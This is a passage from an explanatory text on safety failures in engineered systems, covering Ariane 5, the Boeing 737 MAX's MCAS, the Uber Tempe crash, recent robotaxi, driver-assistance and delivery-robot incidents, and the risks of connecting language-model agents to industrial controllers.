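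The project also missed a good chance to find the problem in its many simulations of the complete flight. Engineers had originally planned to include the real units' electronics and software, but in 1992 they decided to use computer models instead. They argued that the supplier had already qualified the real units, and that the test signals would be too imprecise to check the accuracy of the navigation. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it better to lose some accuracy and test the whole system. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

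According to the Board, the programme had treated software as correct until someone showed it to be at fault. The Board recommended instead assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

### How MCAS moved the tail of the 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both cases a false sensor reading activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

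The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. Boeing added MCAS because the new aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling rules at a high angle of attack in tight, high-speed turns. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

A pilot raises or lowers the nose mainly by using the control column to move the elevators, hinged panels on the tail's horizontal stabiliser. The stabiliser is a small wing that can also tilt. Pilots normally adjust it to trim the aircraft, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down and change the force that pilots felt on the column. If the stabiliser tilts far enough, it can overpower the elevators, and pulling back on the column no longer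 raises the nose.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser as designed. A pilot could interrupt it with the trim switches, but it started again if the reading stayed high. The FAA's (2021) review of the aircraft's return to service listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

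### A stronger function with an old safety assessment

After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), shows how MCAS changed during development.

Boeing had already used a form of MCAS on a military tanker based on its 767, which is partly why its engineers did not consider the function new. The first version for the MAX also worked only at high speed. In flight tests, the MAX then behaved unacceptably when approaching a stall at low speed, so Boeing added low-speed values to the software. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, said the system had changed from relatively benign to "much more aggressive."

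Boeing analysed the safety of revision C of the requirements, which had only the high-speed values. It added the low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment did not need updating. A given movement of the stabiliser does have more effect at high speed, but the low-speed values allowed larger movements.

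The certification rules also drew attention away from the sensors. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the manufacturer has to assess the parts that have changed and the parts those changes affect. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, but MCAS relied on their readings. A false reading could produce misleading warnings on the older model, and on the MAX it could also cause MCAS to move the tail.

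Boeing analysed sensor failures for the whole aircraft, but only in what it considered the worst case, with one sensor not working and the other giving a false reading. It had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. It did not evaluate the failure of one sensor alone, which was enough to start both accidents.

A probability calculation made the design look safer as well. Boeing rated a certain MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no more than one in ten million. To reach that figure, Boeing combined the chance of a system failure with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly:

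- Required probability: 10⁻⁷
- Assumed chance of being in that part of the envelope: 10⁻³
- Failure probability this allows for the system itself: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000

The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a misuse of FAA guidance. In its view, the one-in-a-thousand figure was for choosing which flight tests to perform and should not have counted towards the safety calculation.

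### The assumption that pilots respond in four seconds

Boeing relied on pilots to correct a false activation of MCAS and assumed they would respond within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would have moved 1.08 degrees by then, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. Boeing also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each.

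The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it. The panel found no studies to support the figure. The three-second reaction time dates from decades ago, when crews constantly watched their autopilots. Later FAA studies found that general aviation pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of airline pilots also found much longer delays than the guidance assumed, even for events the pilots expected.

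Flight-recorder data in the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, show how the assumptions failed on Lion Air flight 610. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, as the nose lifted off the runway, and it kept shaking for most of the flight. The two pilots' instruments also showed different speeds and altitudes.

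About two minutes later the crew retracted the flaps, the panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed. The stabiliser then moved nose-down for about ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units (one unit is one degree). This was more than twice as far as Boeing had assumed it would move in a single activation. The crew extended the flaps again, but retracted them a few minutes later.

Over the next five minutes MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up. The main problem in this period was that MCAS kept starting again while the first officer read through a checklist for unreliable airspeed and answered air traffic control. Slow reactions mattered less, since about half the activations lasted four seconds or less and none lasted more than about seven. Boeing's analysis had not properly considered what else a crew might be dealing with after a sensor failure.

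At 6:30:48 a.m. the captain asked the first officer to take control. The stabiliser was at 5.4 units when the next nose-down movement began:

| Start of nose-down movement | Duration in seconds | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest recorded stabiliser position | Recorded force on his column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 | 1 second | 3.4 units | Not given |
| 6:31:15 | 3 | 1 second, then 4 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds |
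| 6:31:27 | 8 | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 6:31:43 | 4 | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |

By the last of these the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute, although the first officer was pulling hard on the column. Boeing's claim that repeated activations were no worse than one assumed that the pilots would fully correct the trim after each. On this flight they corrected it only partially, so the aircraft was further out of trim at the start of each new activation.

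### What Boeing told pilots and regulators

Boeing removed information about MCAS from its draft operating manual for crews during certification. As a result, the FAA board responsible for training requirements did not fully understand the function and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators also counted the lack of information on how to handle failures among the causes of the Lion Air crash.

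Boeing had a commercial reason to present the MAX as very similar to the older 737, because airlines could then move their pilots to it with less training. It asked for exceptions from some current rules, including rules on cockpit alerts, partly because differences between the two models might confuse pilots. This argument assumed that MAX pilots had already flown the older model. But some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight was a new pilot who had gone directly to the MAX.

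The FAA was poorly placed to question these decisions. Under a long-standing system of delegation, Boeing employees approved parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. Their organisation within Boeing had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review but later delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing this work. It also found that Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across so many documents that FAA staff had trouble seeing its importance. The panel did not object in principle to delegation, which is common around the world, but it believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

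*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) puts more of the blame on Boeing's management. Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month inquiry. The factors it identifies include production pressure and a "culture of concealment", as JURIST reported. It also concludes that Boeing was not open with regulators or customers, and dismissed or inadequately addressed its own employees' concerns about MCAS, according to AirInsight (2020). The report is the work of one party's staff, but the technical panel independently found the missing manual entry, the fragmented documents and the pressure on Boeing's certification staff.

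### How far maintenance and crews contributed

The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight, the night before. Engineers had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a faulty one, according to a summary of the investigation, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). After take-off the captain was looking for a checklist when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned him that the aircraft was diving. The nose-down movements continued until the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The crew then adjusted the trim by hand and flew on to Jakarta.

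The captain told the engineers about the disagreeing speed and altitude readings, but not about the shaking column or the cutout switches. He also filed an electronic safety report saying that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction". This was close to the truth, because MCAS was part of that system. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed with a different crew.

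KNKT therefore examined the airline's maintenance and the actions of both crews as well as the design. Better reporting might have kept the aircraft on the ground, but every other MAX would still have depended on a single sensor.

The Ethiopian accident caused a sharper dispute. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gave MCAS, acting on a false sensor reading, as the only probable cause. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought the crew's handling of the emergency should also count as a cause. The bureau left the American comments out of its report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself, an unusual step. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that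 some people involved in the investigation concluded that pilot performance had played a larger part than the design.

The Americans had good reason to want a fuller account of the crew's actions, since investigations are meant to find everything that could prevent another accident. But the crew did use the recommended safeguard. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered flight manuals to include a procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings, the pilots countered MCAS with electric trim, then used the cutout switches, and found that manual trim did not work.

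The Joint Authorities Technical Review offers a likely explanation. Once pilots use the cutout switches, they must move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further the stabiliser has moved. A crew therefore needs to restore the trim electrically before using the switches. The panel also found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel.

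Of these three crews, only the one with an extra pilot in the cockpit saved the aircraft. Recovery was possible, but too uncertain to be the main protection against a single faulty sensor. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it works only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and is limited to inputs that pilots can override with the control column.

### An assumption that nobody has to check

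Reusing software is often sensible. The Ariane engineers had reason to leave working code alone, since any change can introduce new errors. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had no concerns about the high-speed version of MCAS in normal operation. But Leveson and Turner think rewriting the software completely, with a clean and simple design, may be safer in many cases.

In both projects, engineers carried over an assumption that had been reasonable in its original setting, and nobody was clearly responsible for checking it in the new one. The Ariane partners had made the decision about the horizontal bias jointly, and the reasons for it did not appear in the code. Boeing recorded its assumptions on sheets separate from its main requirements database, so a change to MCAS did not automatically prompt anyone to reconsider them. Each Boeing system team assessed the safety of the system it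 designed, and the panel could not identify an independent group that coordinated this work.

Checking would have cost little compared with the losses. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers list every assumption the code makes about the values it receives and compare it with the conditions of the flight. It also wanted outside reviewers to judge whether the arguments were sound, not just whether the checks had been done. Such a list is harder to write for a trained component, because many of the component's assumptions come from its training data and no engineer had to state them.

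## How trained software fails in vehicles, robots and medical devices

Engineers could find the mistakes described so far by reading material such as the Therac-25's code or the specification that left out Ariane 5's trajectory. With a trained component, engineers have little to read except a long list of numbers.

Most of the detailed public evidence about how trained software fails in machines comes from vehicles. The trained part is seldom the only problem in these vehicles' accidents. Engineers also write rules for what a car does when it recognises an object or loses track of one, and those rules can turn a recognition error into an injury.

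### What changes when behaviour is learned

The usual trained component is a neural network. It multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A large network has millions of weights, and no single one contains a rule such as "a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian". An engineer has to test the network on examples to find out how it treats such a person.

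Testing covers only the situations someone thought to include, and a network can be wrong about an unfamiliar object while appearing certain. Many classifiers give each possible label a score and then convert the scores into percentages. The standard formula raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose a classifier knows only vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, and a sheet of plastic blows across the road. The plastic happens to score 6 as a vehicle, 2 as a bicycle and 1 as a pedestrian:

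- Total: e⁶ + e² + e¹ ≈ 403.4 + 7.4 + 2.7 = 413.5
- Share for "vehicle": 403.4 ÷ 413.5 ≈ 97.6%

The shares have to add up to 100%, so even an object that fits none of the labels gets a percentage for each. The 97.6% compares "vehicle" with the other two labels and does not measure how closely the plastic resembles the training examples. Developers can add a label for unknown objects or a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but then they need a rule for what the machine should do when it detects one.

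Retraining can also repair one case and damage another, because the same weights affect both. A toy classifier with two weights is enough to show how. It measures how strongly an image suggests legs and wheels, and labels the object a pedestrian if its total score is above 0.5. At first the score is 2 × legs − 1 × wheels. After engineers find that it misses people pushing bicycles, retraining changes the second weight from 1 to 0.8:

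| Object | Legs | Wheels | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0, pedestrian | 2.0, pedestrian |
| Person pushing a bicycle | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4, missed | 0.56, pedestrian |
| Person riding a bicycle | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4, correctly left out | 0.6, wrongly a pedestrian |

The change fixes the known error, but the classifier now mistakes cyclists for pedestrians, and a car might predict that the cyclists will move at walking speed. Other weights would get all three cases right, but the engineers would have to know to retest cyclists. Retraining a real network may change millions of weights at once, so after a repair engineers need to retest situations that the network handled correctly before.

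### The last six seconds at Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system. The system was driving at about 45 miles per hour, the speed limit, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

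The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted each object's path by combining the object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was normally to continue along its lane.

Developers usually give the task of classifying objects to a trained component. The rules for using the classification were design decisions, and three of them mattered at Tempe:

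- When an object's class changed, the system ignored its earlier positions and treated it as new.
- An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system assumed it would stay where it was.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal of crossing. The system could predict a crossing from the person's movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

The woman was crossing about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian:

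| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
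| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer; braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds; gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | Not given | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected her continuously and recorded her moving towards the car's lane. But each time the system changed her classification, it discarded the earlier positions that showed this movement. Whenever the classification stayed the same for a moment, the system assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle, so it predicted that she would travel along the next lane instead of across it.

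The system could therefore have misclassified her as a bicycle and still predicted a collision if it had kept a record of her previous positions. Engineers could have found the rule that discarded this record by reading the design, without examining any neural network weights.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers had limited how hard the system could brake. It could slow the car at no more than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 percent of the acceleration due to gravity, and could increase that deceleration by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit.

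When an emergency began, the system waited one second before braking, a delay Uber called action suppression. This gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay started. If the danger remained after the second, the system braked hard only if it could prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. It would not brake as hard as it could just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

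Uber introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The concern was reasonable, since an experimental system will produce false alarms and sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash. Uber's mistake was to make the operator the main protection in an emergency but leave her to notice it herself.

The delay was not the only obstacle to stopping, as some arithmetic with Uber's limits shows:

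- Time for braking to build up to its maximum: 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds
- Time left when the system recognised the emergency: 1.2 seconds
- Distance needed to stop from 45 miles per hour within both limits: about 42 metres, or 140 feet
- Distance to the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash: roughly 160 feet

Even without the one-second delay, the car would have hit her before it reached the system's maximum braking. But it could have stopped within its normal limits if the system had predicted her path when it first classified her as a bicycle. The rules for predicting movement therefore took away more braking time than the delay did, though harder braking in that last second would have reduced the impact speed, which was 39 miles per hour.

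Uber later removed the delay, allowed the system to brake to reduce the severity of a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the new version would have recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own repair, but the changes do address the faults found in the data.

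### What Uber's managers had decided

The Volvo left the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled both whenever its driving system was active. Uber and Volvo said this was because the Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one of two conflicting commands.

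Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because braking delayed its arrival long enough for her to move out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support by recreating the crash with a dummy on a closed course. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

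NTSB found that Uber's own system was in some respects worse at emergency braking than the factory system, which undercuts one possible justification for switching the factory system off. The technical conflict between the two systems was also solvable. By December 2018, when Uber resumed testing on public roads, it had changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on a way to choose between braking commands, so the Volvo system could stay on.

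Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road from the driver's seat while a second recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber described the change as an operational decision that allowed it to put more test cars on the road. It left nobody else in the car to watch the road or notice that the driver had stopped watching it.

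The operator at Tempe was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the crash and back at the road about one second before it. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. Uber prohibited phone use and filmed its operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed recordings of this operator before the crash.

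Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, but it did not require its software to account for them. It trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met them during tests. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads.

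The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. That ranking is open to question because Uber had designed a car that relied on the operator in an emergency, removed the second operator who might have noticed her distraction, and disabled the automatic emergency braking that might have compensated for it. Investigators trying to prevent another crash would learn more from Uber's decisions than from hers.

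### Cruise and the choice of a safe state

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her 20 feet, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). She was seriously injured but survived.

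The taxi had no operator on board. Its software classified the impact as a side collision and began to pull the car over, as Fortune (2024) describes. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision, since a car that stops in the middle of a busy road can cause another crash, but with a person under the car, the safe response was to stay still.

The engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes for Cruise and found three errors behind the car's failure to make an emergency stop, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2024). The system did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. The instruction to pull over may have worked as designed, but it depended on information that a collision is especially likely to corrupt. A car's sensors cannot easily detect a person underneath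 it, so a rule that keeps the car stopped only when they detect someone will let it move when they fail to do so. A more cautious rule would keep the car stopped after any contact with a person until someone had checked around and underneath it.

But such a rule would make cars block traffic after harmless contacts, and a stopped car can be dangerous on a fast road. Remote staff could decide when it was safe to move, but they would need a clear view of what had happened. Fortune reports that Cruise's long internal investigation could not establish exactly what its remote assistance team had seen that evening.

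California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said that at a meeting the morning after the accident, Cruise had failed to disclose that the car moved forward after the first impact and dragged the woman, as Cruise itself later reported. Regulators therefore first had to judge the safety of the cars without knowing about the dragging.

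The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators and found no intentional deception, although the regulators' information was incomplete. The firm examined about 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, according to notes on the review by Dan Luu. But Cruise had commissioned the review, and the lawyers did not interview the regulators. They also left it to engineers to assess the safety of Cruise's cars and operations.

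When the firm's findings came out in January 2024, the Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the federal road safety regulator were still investigating Cruise. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that by then Cruise's chief executive had resigned, and the company had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff.

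### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, issued two recalls within weeks of each other in 2026. In the United States, a vehicle recall commits the manufacturer to correct a safety defect, which for a robotaxi can be done with a software update.

In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over the risk that they would drive onto flooded roads, a problem linked to San Antonio, Texas. Dent (2026), in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, also mentions an earlier recall over school buses. The next recall concerned freeway construction. Its history appears in Jacobs, in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*:

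- 11 April: an incident on a freeway led Waymo to review how its cars handled closures.
- 19 April: five similar events occurred in Phoenix.
- Shortly afterwards: Waymo's field safety committee restricted freeway driving in the affected situations.
- 18 May: seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.
- 8 June: Waymo's safety board approved a recall of 3,871 vehicles.

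Some of the cars had passed signs saying the ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo wrote in its recall filing that the system might enter a construction zone because it fails to recognise it, or because it is "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

The two reasons require different repairs. If the system did not recognise the zone, engineers need better training examples or better detection of cones and signs. If it recognised the zone but ranked another hazard higher, engineers need to change how it ranks hazards, and more pictures of cones might not help. Waymo planned to improve both the detection of construction zones and the cars' behaviour inside them.

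A recall is stronger evidence of a defect than an accusation, because the manufacturer has accepted that its vehicles need a correction. Waymo's recall shows what the company did not yet know about its software when it allowed the cars onto freeways, but it does not show that the cars crash more often than human drivers. Waymo had already reviewed the problem and limited its cars' freeway driving before the events of 18 May, which suggests that the first restrictions were too narrow.

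Flooded roads and construction zones also differ from the Tempe crossing in that authorities often know where they are. A company can send its cars a flood warning or a map of closures to keep them away, without relying on a camera to recognise water or an unusual arrangement of cones. The cars still have to be able to recognise the danger themselves in case the warning is late or the map is wrong.

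### The investigation of Comma.ai

On 21 September 2026, the US road safety regulator began investigating Comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device for existing cars. The device runs openpilot, software that adjusts a car's speed and keeps it in its lane while the driver remains responsible. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that the investigation covers five crashes that killed three people and injured eleven. The regulator is examining whether the system failed to detect or respond to stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane.

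The investigation is preliminary, and the regulator has not found a defect. It still has to establish which hardware and software were active in each crash. In one, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota ran into an empty police car standing in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of Comma.ai's software that other developers had modified.

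Comma.ai publishes openpilot's code, so anyone can change it and install the result. Outsiders can also look for errors, an advantage over software that only its manufacturer can inspect. But tests of the official version are weak evidence about a modified one, especially if the change affects braking. The device that runs openpilot also works in more than 325 car models, whose brakes and sensors may differ. The company, the person who changed the software or the driver who installed it could be responsible for testing a particular combination of software and car, and each might assume that someone else had done it.

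Comma.ai's website already warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect the system's performance. The company requires drivers to be ready to take over, and its device uses a camera to check whether they are distracted or drowsy. If investigators confirm that the system missed the stopped cars, the question will be whether the driver was adequate protection against a known limitation. They may find instead that modified software or a driver's actions caused some of the crashes. TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes* reports that more than 30,000 vehicles have the device.

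### A delivery robot at a red light

On the evening of 26 October 2026, a delivery robot made by Starship Technologies entered a junction in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light, according to the bus company and other road users. Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026) reports that a city bus braked sharply and hit the robot, and that up to nine passengers fell and were injured. The robots carry loads of up to 15 kilograms and would do little damage to a bus. The braking hurt the passengers, so an assessment that considered only the robot's weight and speed would have missed the hazard.

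El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports a provisional explanation from Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo. He said that it was dark and that a lit billboard behind the traffic lights might have confused the system. The pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up from the robot's position, which made them harder to tell apart. A light sensor had not worked properly, and the absence of approaching vehicles might have influenced the robot's decision to cross.

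If this account is right, several protections failed together. The lights were hard to read, and the check for traffic did not make up for it. But Aaviksoo gave this explanation within days of the accident, while Starship's internal investigation was still open, and the company has an interest in how people understand the crash.

Starship's robots had crossed the same junction successfully more than 4,000 times. As with the trouble-free batches in Reactor 6, that total means little unless an investigator knows how many crossings happened in the dark, with the billboard lit and the signals aligned.

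The bus company said that the robot drove away after the crash. Aaviksoo disputes this in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, saying that the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes and contacted staff, who were supposed to move it off the road. The bus had left, and Starship's staff saw no police or rescue vehicles, so they considered the matter closed. The injured passengers had been inside the bus, so, as in San Francisco, the people responsible for the machine after the collision could not easily see who had been hurt.

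Estonian rules require a robot's operator to ensure that it stops after an accident and poses no further danger. If the operator can recognise that someone is injured, for example through a camera, they must notify the emergency services. Starship's staff do not watch the robots constantly. Aaviksoo said that doing so would be neither physically possible nor economically sustainable with several thousand in use. Occasional supervision makes sense for a machine that usually moves slowly along a pavement, but the robot must then detect that it needs help before it enters the road.

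Starship removed the junction from its delivery route during the investigation, according to the Russian-language article *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026). The company said it would mainly improve the software. Avoiding the junction gives immediate protection there, but the robots could meet a similar arrangement of lights elsewhere.

### Software that guides a surgeon

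Medical devices can use trained components even when a person makes all the movements. A surgical navigation system tracks an instrument and displays the position of its tip on a scan of the patient. A trained component might outline an artery on that scan, and the surgeon then moves the instrument by hand, guided by the display. An outline a few millimetres out of place may look as clear as a correct one, and it can be as dangerous as a wrong command to a motor.

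A surgeon can stop at any moment, as a car can, but needs some sign that the display is wrong. Direct sight of the tissue or a second way of measuring the instrument's position could provide one. A confidence score from the same trained component would be a weaker check, because these components can give wrong answers high scores, as when the plastic sheet scored 97.6% as a vehicle.

Finding the cause of an injury can also be harder in an operating theatre than on a road. Damage to an artery might come from the software, the surgeon's technique, unusual anatomy or a patient who moved after the scan. Hospitals and manufacturers report malfunctions and injuries to the FDA, but a report does not prove that the device caused the injury. If reports increase after a manufacturer adds a trained component, investigators have good reason to examine that component, though wider use of the device could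 also explain the increase.

Investigators at Tempe could separate the classifier's errors from the effects of the braking rules because the car had recorded both, along with the operator's response. A surgical navigation system would need a similar record of the scan, the position it calculated for the instrument and the image it showed the surgeon. Engineers would also need the version of the software used in the operation. Without it, they might be unable to reproduce the error, because later retraining could have changed the software's output.

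## What happens when language models are connected to industrial equipment

A large language model is more general than the trained components in cars and delivery robots, which do narrow jobs such as labelling an object or reading a traffic light. Developers train it on huge amounts of text, and it responds to a written request, called a prompt, by generating more text. A company can connect one to a machine through a language-model agent, a program in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Each tool is ordinary software, such as a program that reads a sensor or changes a controller's set point.

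The same agent can look up a pump in a manual, diagnose a fault in the pump and change its speed, without engineers writing a separate program for each job. That flexibility appeals to industry, but it makes agents hard to test, because nobody can list in advance every request and reading they will have to handle.

### The layers of a plant

Industrial plants usually separate their operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes, from the computers that run the business. Engineers often describe the arrangement with the Purdue Model, which has levels from 0 to 5. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses this model to show where AI has a role or could have one. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the United States,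 Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A sawmill's drying kiln, a heated chamber in which boards lose their moisture, can illustrate the levels:

| Level | Example at a sawmill | AI uses in CISA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Humidity sensor, vents and steam valve | Supplying data to train models |
| 1: local controllers | Controller that moves the vents to hold the humidity steady | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
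| 2: local supervision | Operator's screen for one kiln | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Stored readings from all the kilns | Predicting maintenance and advising operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Orders, schedules and accounts | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant data |

AI at levels 0 to 3 typically consists of predictive models trained on plant data. Language models are usually used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the plant. A mistake at those levels can still affect a machine, for example through a bad maintenance schedule, but only if someone acts on it. If an agent has a tool that writes directly to a level 1 controller, its mistakes can affect the machine without anyone acting on them.

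### From a sensor reading to a new set point

Suppose a sawmill lets an agent manage the humidity in its kiln. A single action might go like this:

1. The sensor measures a relative humidity of 65.2%, which the controller stores as the whole number 652.
2. A tool reads the number and passes it to the model as text, along with any description the engineers have supplied.
3. The model interprets the reading as too humid and generates a request to lower the set point to 60%.
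4. Another tool converts 60% to 600 and writes it to the controller.
5. The controller opens the vents, and the air in the kiln becomes drier.

The stored number has no unit or decimal point. If the description leaves out the scale, the model has to infer that 652 means 65.2%. A scaling mistake in step 4 could send 60 instead of 600 and set the humidity to 6%. The tool can reject a value far outside the normal range, but it will accept a wrong value within that range, such as 50% for a batch of thick boards that needs 70%.

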